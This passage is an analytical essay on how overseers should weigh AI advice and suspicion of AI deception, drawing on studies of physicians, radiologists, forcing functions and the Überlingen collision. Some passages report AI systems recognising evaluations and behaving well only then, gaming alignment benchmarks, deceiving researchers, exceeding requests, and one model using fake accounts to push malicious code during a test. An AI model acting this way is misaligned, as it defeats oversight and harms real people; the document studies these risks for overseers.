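An overseer would normally become less suspicious after seeing a system behave well in many tests. Her suspicion should fall much less if a misleading system could recognise the tests and behave well only during them. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

Suppose the overseer starts with a 5% suspicion that the AI is trying to mislead her. She thinks 60% of misleading systems would fail the developer's tests, and the other 40% would recognise the tests and pass. If honest systems always pass, a pass should lower her suspicion to about 2%. When the AI next contradicts her, its chance of being right will be about 0.77 instead of 0.70. Repeating the same kind of test 1,000 times wouldn't lower her suspicion any further, because the misleading systems that remain would pass every time.

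Tests do catch some deceptive systems. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. Since models can fail such tests, passing them is some evidence that a system is not deceptive. But an overseer would find it hard to justify ruling out deception entirely in models of this kind.

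A pass is harder to interpret when the model failed earlier and the developer retrained it. The training may have removed the tendency to deceive, or taught the model to pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model has the aims its developers intended. In the example above, if training against the tests raised the share of misleading systems that pass from 40% to 100%, a pass would be no evidence of honesty.

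A disagreement between Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard this can be to settle. AISI set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

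Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the evaluation. Both explanations predict better test results, so the results don't show which is right. Suppose a newer model completed 43 runs without any such action. Starting from a uniform prior, the overseer should put the chance of one in the next run at 1/45, or about 2%. She could apply that figure to real use only if the model behaved the same way there. Evaluation awareness might also make a model look worse than it is, if the model took more liberties because it saw the test as a game. A model that breaks the rules of a hacking exercise won't necessarily lie about a medical scan, though its behaviour is a reason to be less sure of its aims.

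METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised the same worry when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's main disagreement with the report was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's evidence that the model was safe.

### Harmless because it was weak

An AI may have done no serious harm only because it wasn't capable of any. That inability is a good reason to think it hasn't caused serious harm so far, but it is no evidence that the AI is honest, just as never stealing from a safe is no evidence of honesty in a clerk who has never had the key. The AI's record also stops being reassuring once it becomes capable of serious harm.

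Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misaligned aims with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

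Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. A favourable review would deserve less weight under those terms, because the public might never have seen an unfavourable one. But this review is quite critical, and METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

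If the reviewers are right about why the risk was low, an overseer can rely on these models not to cause a catastrophe, but she can't extend that confidence to their successors. Anthropic argues, among other things, that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This argument is less convincing to the extent that the earlier models were harmless because they were weak. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its assessment, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

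Claude, Anthropic's own AI, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review. Praise from Claude would be almost no evidence, since a Claude with bad aims would have every reason to write it too. A specific criticism that readers could check would be worth much more.

Noticing nothing odd about an AI should do little to lower an overseer's suspicion that it is misleading her. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found that physicians made harmful decisions far more often with an AI that was secretly working against them than with one that was helping, and that hardly any of them suspected it.

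### When suspicion becomes an excuse

An overseer can explain away any unwelcome answer as a lie. Suppose an AI tells a safety researcher that her method for controlling AI systems doesn't work. She could reply that a dangerous AI would want her to abandon a good method. But she could dismiss praise just as easily, since a dangerous AI would also want her to rely on a bad method. If she suspects deception only when the AI criticises her method, no answer can change her mind.

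This is a serious objection to taking deception into account, because the overseer can rarely prove that an AI is honest. But ignoring the possibility of deception would also be a mistake, as the table shows. She can answer the objection by setting m before the dispute, applying Christensen's Independence principle to the AI's motives as well as its competence. She can consider how the system did in tests, whether similar systems have deceived people, who runs this one and what they would gain by misleading her, but not the fact that its answer seems wrong to her.

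She may reasonably set m higher for some subjects than others. An AI with bad aims would have more reason to lie about whether its own code is safe than about matrix multiplication, so she might use 10% for the first and 1% for the second. She has to choose these values before she knows which answer the AI will give.

The contradiction is also evidence about the AI's honesty, but the overseer should count it only once. If she starts with m at 5%, a contradiction raises it to 15% and leaves the AI with a 0.70 chance of being right, which already accounts for her higher suspicion. If she puts the 15% back into the formula as a new starting value, she will get about 0.50, and if she keeps doing this, she can become nearly certain that the AI is lying without learning anything new.

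An overseer can test whether her suspicion is sincere by checking whether she also applies it when the AI agrees with her. If she says there is a 20% chance that the AI is misleading, she can justify siding with herself in a dispute. But she must then also accept that when they agree, there is a 7% chance that both are wrong, compared with 1.3% if she were certain the AI was honest. If she applies the 20% only when the AI contradicts her, she is dismissing its evidence.

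Nobody can calculate m precisely, since there is no long list of AI systems known to have been honest or dishonest. Two careful overseers might well choose 1% and 10%. In this example, the AI's chance of being right when it contradicts them would be 0.80 and 0.60, respectively. Both should think it is probably right, though they might disagree about what to do.

Checking the AI's answer helps more than arguing over the exact value of m. Suppose the overseer starts with m at 5% and asks a colleague who is also right 80% of the time, makes independent errors, and hasn't seen the AI's answer or its arguments. The AI's chance of being right rises from 0.70 to 0.90 if the colleague agrees with it, and falls to 0.37 if the colleague agrees with the overseer. In the second case, the chance that the AI is misleading her rises to about a third.

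## How do people respond when an AI contradicts them?

Many experiments have tested whether people give an AI's answers too much weight or too little. The results depend heavily on what researchers count as a mistake. An AI that is right in 70% of disagreements is still wrong in 30% of them, so accepting a wrong answer isn't irrational in itself.

### What counts as relying too much?

Some measures are based only on outcomes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they override it when it is wrong. A perfect score is 100% on both, which nobody could reliably achieve without already knowing the answers.

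Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define a person's reliance level as:

P(she goes with the AI | she and the AI disagree)

She over-relies if her level is higher than the rational decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower.

The two approaches can give opposite verdicts. Suppose an overseer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70. It is very confident on 40 of the questions and right on 38 of them, fairly confident on another 40 and right on 24, and unsure on the last 20 and right on 8. An overseer who knew these rates would follow the AI except when it was unsure. The table compares her with two others:

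| Overseer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers rejected | Disagreements decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Makes the best use of the AI's confidence | 89% | 40% | 74 |
| Follows the AI 60 times, not always wisely | 66% | 53% | 62 |

The third overseer accepts 14 wrong answers and the ideal one accepts 18, so the ideal overseer looks more prone to over-reliance if we judge only by outcomes. By Guo and colleagues' definition, the third overseer relies on the AI too little, because she follows it in 60% of disagreements and should follow it in 80%. They think this confusion is common in the research. A person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone has probably followed it too rarely, yet several studies have blamed the loss mainly on people accepting wrong answers and called it over-reliance.

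Guo and colleagues also separate two reasons for a poor result. The third overseer follows the AI 60 times, and she could get 70 disagreements right if she chose the best 60 cases. She loses four correct answers by following the AI too seldom. She loses another eight by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the AI more would address only the loss of four. If the AI and the overseer were each right half the time at every level of AI confidence, it wouldn't matter how often she followed it.

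The rational decision-maker in this comparison knows how often each side is right. A person who has seen ten resolved cases doesn't, so she can fall short of that standard without being biased. Outcome rates are still useful if researchers look at both rates together. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted more of the AI's right answers than people whose explanations only listed important features. They also kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made them more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

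### Physicians and the wrong labels

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports evidence of over-reliance from two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The AI's labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

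In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

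How much the recoveries should have lowered the physicians' trust in the labels depends on how large a difference they expected between the two groups. On average, a physician treated about 17 "less sensitive" patients and saw about 12 recover. Suppose she thought the labels meant that 70% of highly sensitive patients would recover with the drug but only 40% of the others. Twelve recoveries out of 17 are about 26 times as likely if the true rate is 70% as if it is 40%, so a physician who began 90% confident in the labels should have ended at about 26%. If she thought the labels meant 70% and 60%, the same recoveries should have lowered her confidence only to about 86%. The physicians knew that one group was supposed to respond better, but not by how much, so some of them may have had little reason to abandon the labels.

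The physicians' rating for the "less sensitive" patients was also almost exactly right. They misjudged the other group, where a typical physician left only three of 30 patients untreated and so had little chance to see how many would have recovered anyway. Their decisions limited what they could learn, as with the physician who sends patients home and never hears what happened.

The physicians' errors in the second experiment are harder to excuse. This time 70% of patients recovered whether or not they had the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The 118 physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. A typical physician had left about 25 patients untreated and seen about 18 of them recover, which was ample evidence that the drug did very little. But the AI didn't cause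 all of this error, because people often come to believe in useless treatments when most patients get better anyway. The clearest sign of the AI's influence is the 20-point gap between the two groups' ratings.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these doctors whether the AI had been validated. They argue, however, that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries. This seems right for the second experiment but is less clear for the first.

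Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the same labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that weren't explicitly attributed to an AI. The results may therefore reflect trust in official-looking categories more than trust in machines. The physicians also had no opinions of their own about the patients for the AI to contradict, so an overseer who has already made up her mind might respond differently.

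Physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, found that people who said they relied on the system more also followed its advice more, with a correlation of 0.43. Their self-reports still accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed the advice, so asking overseers how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

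### Losing a right answer

In other experiments, clinicians could check the AI's answers against their own medical knowledge. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with accurate suggestions.

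Bihorac also describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided.

A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that people over-relied on the AI, because anyone who gives its advice some weight will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. To show over-reliance, researchers need evidence that the clinicians had good reason to reject the advice when they saw it. One of Qazi's cases provides such evidence. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse through the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested a different disease, ALS, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the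 physicians' notes. A physician could have noticed the missing test without knowing the right diagnosis.

For the same reason, steady performance isn't always a good sign. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study of explanations written by language models. The explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both are changes from the same starting point, laypeople would benefit overall as long as the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and its explanation convincing. This may reflect their expertise, but physicians who ignored the AI completely would be just as steady. Measuring how much physicians improve when the AI is right would show which it is.

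### Sticking to a first estimate

Psychologists studied how people take advice long before chatbots existed. In a typical experiment, a person estimates something, such as the year of a historical event, then sees someone else's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight she puts on the advice is:

(final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 1800, sees an adviser's estimate of 1850 and settles on 1815, she has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The average weight people give advice is often about that, which means they favour their own estimates even when they have no reason to think themselves better than the adviser. But Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported in 2009 that many people don't change their estimates at all, while others move about halfway to the adviser's.

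Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger proposed in 2000 that people lean towards their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them but not the reasons behind an adviser's. This is similar to Worsnip's point about how well supported an estimate of someone's reliability is. Their explanation doesn't show that people are right to favour their own estimates, since an adviser usually has reasons too.

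Favouring your own estimate does little harm when the adviser is no more accurate than you, but the harm grows as AI advisers improve. Suppose an overseer and her adviser are each typically off by 10 units, and their errors are independent. If she gives the adviser's estimate a weight of 0.5, which is the best choice, her typical error falls to about 7.1. With a weight of 0.3 it falls to 7.6, so she still gets most of the benefit. Now suppose the adviser is an AI that is typically off by only 5 units. The best weight is then 0.8, which would give a typical error of about 4.5. With her usual 0.3, her typical error would be 7.2, which is worse than the 5 she would get by copying the AI.

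### Radiologists who updated in the wrong direction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how experts combine an AI's opinion with their own. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. They sometimes saw an AI's probability for each condition, sometimes the patient's clinical history, sometimes both and sometimes neither. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

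The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer, closing about 18% of the average gap, but they became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, by about 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give the wrong weight to each source:

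new odds = (likelihood ratio from the AI)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

A perfect Bayesian would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's prediction and their own view. The radiologists' average weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. She should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues found, she would move only to about 38%. They call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect", and it is a form of dismissal.

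Radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight can't explain the whole result, because a radiologist who moved in the right direction but not far enough would still benefit from seeing the prediction. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Mistaking an AI's figure for new evidence can move someone in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts this patient at 40%, and the AI says 30%. Compared with the 10% starting point, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the AI's figure is based on the same X-ray. If it already takes into account everything she noticed, and the AI is more accurate on such images, she should move down towards 30%. If she treats the figure as new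 evidence and uses the average weights, she will move up to about 50%. Similarly, when the AI gave the real radiologists a probability between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities on average than they did without it, whereas a Bayesian would have reported lower ones.

Simply telling these radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. If the radiologist in the example gave full weight to both sources but still treated them as independent, she would count the X-ray twice, and her estimate would rise to 72%. Giving the AI too little weight partly offsets that error.

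The average also hides cases in which the AI clearly helped. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when they had been uncertain themselves. They became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, or when they had already been confident that a condition was absent.

Dislike of the AI doesn't seem to explain why the radiologists gave its predictions little weight. They had read about its performance and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% of those surveyed thought it was inaccurate. The algorithm dates from 2019, and a newer one might earn more weight, but a better AI wouldn't stop radiologists from counting the same X-ray twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's.

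The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study went wrong mainly because they overruled it for the wrong defendants, not because of how often they overruled it. Guo and colleagues would call this discrimination loss. A court could not have identified the good judges by counting each judge's overrides.

### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people dislike advice from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people bet on forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do. Those who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019),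 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the model make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants generally hadn't. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. So a person may trust a machine more than a stranger, trust herself more than either, and lose trust in the machine after seeing it make mistakes.

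Losing confidence in a program after it fails can be rational, because a program that makes an error will often repeat it on every similar case, while a person's mistake may be a one-off. The aversion in the 2015 experiments is harder to defend, because participants rejected the model after seeing it make fewer or smaller errors than the alternative.

Newer studies of medical advice give mixed results, which seem to depend partly on who is receiving it:

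- **Patients and the public.** *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People were biased against advice they believed an AI had helped to write, even when the label said that a physician had been involved too.
- **Physicians reading X-rays.** In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice more highly when the label said it came from an AI than when it said a human radiologist. All the advice was correct.
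- **Internal medicine faculty.** *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomised study from October 2026. Physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought it came from.

The effect of a label can also be small. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, about 1,500 people read health advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. After allowing for the other factors in the experiment, the label accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice and about 1% in whether they thought someone should take it.

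According to a summary from epocrates, a medical reference service, algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. The forecasters in Logg and colleagues' paper fit this pattern, since they gave algorithms less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. The internal medicine faculty fit it less well. A count of studies can't show how strong the aversion was or whether the advice deserved more weight than it got.

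None of these comparisons shows whether people gave the AI the right weight. Physicians who treat AI and human advice identically are making a mistake if one is much more reliable than the other. For example, if they give every adviser a weight of 0.3, they may give a very good AI too little weight. To find out whether she is averse to AI, an overseer should compare how far she moves toward the AI's answer with how far its record justifies moving, not with how far she would move for a colleague.

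### Do people and AI do better together?

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they are more accurate together than either is alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of many experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than both when people alone had outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI alone had outperformed people. The combination also tended to do worse on decision tasks, while results for content creation were more promising. Vinas and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people and AI together can outperform either alone, which is true for some tasks but not on average.

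People's tendency to favour their own answers may explain part of this pattern. Suppose an overseer and an AI answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The better judge is right on 900 and the other on 800, with independent errors, so they disagree on 260. If the overseer follows the AI in a random 30% of the disagreements, she will get 870 right if she is the better judge, but only 830 if the AI is. Now suppose that she chooses well when to follow the AI, and so gains another 40 correct answers in either case. If she is the better judge, she will get 910, which is complementarity because it beats the 900 she would get alone. If the AI is the better judge, she will get 870, which is 30 fewer than if she had followed it every time.

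*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a chatbot did better on several patient care tasks than physicians without one. This is a good reason to give physicians a chatbot, but it shows complementarity only if they also did better than the chatbot would have done alone.

The small LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues is a clearer success, since people who saw the AI's explanations were right more often than the AI. But the researchers had selected questions on which the AI was wrong 40% of the time, which left people plenty of mistakes to correct. If the AI were wrong on 2% of questions, even a perfect overseer could raise accuracy by only two percentage points.

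In Agarwal and colleagues' study, combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' judgements could have improved only modestly on the AI alone. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random patient with a condition would be given a higher probability of having it than a random patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, and the best possible combination would have scored 0.88. Because the radiologists combined the two badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients would be best diagnosed by either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Many more patients would benefit from having both if the radiologists combined the information correctly.

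Some radiologists already seem to do this better than others. About 48% of radiologists became more accurate on average when they saw the AI's predictions. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. According to a 2026 analysis by Martin that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more.

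## How can an overseer avoid both over-reliance and dismissal?

### From a belief to an action

Once an overseer has estimated how likely the AI is to be right, she still has to decide what to do, which also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an AI warns of a danger, and missing a real danger would cost ten times as much as reacting to a false alarm. Let p be her probability, after taking the warning into account, that the danger is real. If she ignores the warning, her expected cost is 10p. If she acts on it, her expected cost is 1 − p. She should act when:

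10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

That is about 9%. In general, if a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, the threshold is F/(F + M).

An overseer can therefore think the AI is probably wrong and still be right to act on its warning. The physician whose credence in heart trouble rose from 0.05 to 0.24 was in this position. She updated by the correct amount, though a colleague who saw only that she admitted the patient might suspect automation bias.

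The threshold also applies when the overseer suspects a danger and the AI sees none. If she concludes that the AI is 85% likely to be right, there is still a 15% chance of danger, and she should keep her precaution. Because missing a real danger would do much more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution, she should often side with whoever raises the alarm, even if the other is the better judge.

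The overseer may also be able to get more information before she acts. Suppose she thinks the probability of danger is 20%, and she counts the loss from a false alarm as 1 and from a missed danger as 10. If she acts on the warning at once, her expected loss is 0.8. A further test would catch 90% of real dangers and wrongly signal danger in 10% of safe cases. If she acts only after a positive result, her expected loss falls to 0.28, so the test is worth running if the loss from running it is less than 0.52.

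A check is worth running only if one of its results would change what she does. The same test would be worthless if her probability of danger were 60%, because a negative result would lower it only to 14% and she would still act. It would also be worthless at 1%, because a positive result would raise the probability only to about 8%, which is too low for her to act.

Waiting for a result is risky if the harm could happen before it arrives. In the 20% case, she should wait for even a free test only if a real danger has less than about a 29% chance of causing harm before the result comes in. Sometimes she can make waiting safe. For example, a software reviewer can hold back a suspicious change overnight, which does little harm whether or not the AI is right.

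### Thinking before seeing the answer

These calculations are only as accurate as the overseer's probability estimate. People give AI advice too much weight in some settings and too little in others. One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and makes people think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

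| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, though on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. But their overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that they also rejected some good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people's accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, these rough figures imply that the forcing designs would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about a fifth of questions. If the AI were wrong on 5%, the designs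 would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that recording a judgement first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking seem to have benefited more than others, so the results might differ for professional overseers.

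Later work has extended the idea to other tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. It says the 2021 experiment required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of that experiment's three designs did. Such a requirement would be one-sided, because an overseer who has to list reasons the AI could be wrong will usually find some. She should also have to list reasons she could be wrong herself.

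Recording her judgement first also keeps an overseer's errors more independent of the AI's and lets her check her own calibration later. But she may then defend what she wrote, since people tend to favour their own first estimates. She can guard against this by also writing down what she will believe if the AI disagrees. Before opening the AI's reading of a scan, a radiologist might write "80% sure there is no tumour, but 45% if the AI reports one". She has then decided how much weight to give the AI before she can be annoyed by its answer. If the AI's reasons contain something new, she can still revise the 45%.

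### Training, second opinions and a log

Training helps most when overseers learn where an AI tends to fail. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with an overseer. It is right in only 6 of the 30 that involve scans from an old machine, and in 64 of the other 70. If the overseer always follows the AI, she will get 70 right. If she learns only that it is wrong 30% of the time and rejects a random 30% of its answers, she will get about 58 right. If she learns that it is usually wrong about scans from the old machine, she can reject just those 30 answers and get 88 right. Specific knowledge like this can reduce both over-reliance and dismissal, while a general warning reduces over-reliance by increasing dismissal.

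General training has a mixed record. It didn't protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from planted errors, or stop the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study from giving their AI too little weight. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of clinical decisions in which forcing functions improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about biases in advance.

A second human opinion can reduce both errors if the colleague gives it before seeing either answer. A colleague who hears the overseer's view first may simply repeat it, which makes dismissal more likely, and one who sees the AI's answer first may be swayed by that instead. Asking only when the AI disagrees, as some medical ethicists suggest, leaves shared errors unchecked. (Some methods of scalable oversight avoid swaying people by having the AI show evidence without a verdict.)

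The most informative procedure is probably a log of disagreements, because it can show an overseer which error she is making. Suppose she logs 400 disagreements in a year. She followed the AI in 240 of them and kept her own answer in 160. She then picks a quarter of each group at random and finds out who was right:

| What she did | Cases resolved | AI was right | She was right |
|---|---|---|---|
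| Followed the AI | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Kept her own answer | 40 | 26 | 14 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she has been dismissing the AI, since it was right in most of the cases where she overruled it. If it had instead been right in only 24 of the 60 cases where she followed it, she would have been over-relying on it. The log doesn't cover the cases where they agreed, so she should also check a few of those at random.

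Even this much work gives only a rough answer. If the AI was right in 26 of the 40 cases where she overruled it, its true success rate in such cases could be from about 50% to 78%. She also has to record what she believed, not just what she did. If she acts on every warning with more than a 9% chance of being real, most of the warnings she follows may be false, and a log of her actions alone would make her look gullible.

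Checking randomly chosen cases also gives the overseer some protection against an AI that is trying to mislead her. If she chooses the cases only after it has answered, it can't lie only in the ones that nobody will check.

### A rule fixed in advance

An overseer can also use the log to compare her decisions with a simple rule. In the example, she decided 62 of the 100 resolved disagreements correctly, but she would have got 74 right by always following the AI. However, a fixed rule leaves out what the overseer knows about a particular case, so it can make the most skilful overseers' decisions worse, as it would have done for the best of the bail judges.

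Aviation adopted a fixed rule for conflicts between human and automated instructions after people died without one. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system (TCAS) that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. TCAS isn't an AI in the modern sense, but its instructions can contradict an air traffic controller's, and the pilots have to decide which to follow.

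*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the collision of a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two workstations, was late to notice that the aircraft were converging at the same height. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on board, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilot complied, but the Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued, although the copilot questioned this twice. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

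The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Either source could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS was sending the two aircraft in opposite directions, and the BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would also have worked if TCAS had not intervened.

The Tupolev crew's decision was more reasonable than it may sound. Their flight manual described keeping a lookout and obeying the controller as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. International rules weren't clear about what to do if the controller and TCAS conflicted. The copilot's doubts were a second opinion, but they didn't help because nobody acted on them.

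In August 2002, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) asked governments in a letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), to stress that pilots should follow the collision avoidance system's instruction even if a controller contradicts it. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the organization had begun reviewing its rules after a report on a 2001 near miss over Japan, in which a crew had also disobeyed the system. It strengthened its procedures in 2003. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* tells pilots to follow the system over the controller unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

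Regulators and safety advisers have disagreed about the exceptions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) also lets pilots depart from the instruction if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it, but they then take responsibility for avoiding it. FlightGlobal quotes safety advice that pilots should follow the instruction even then, because they may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

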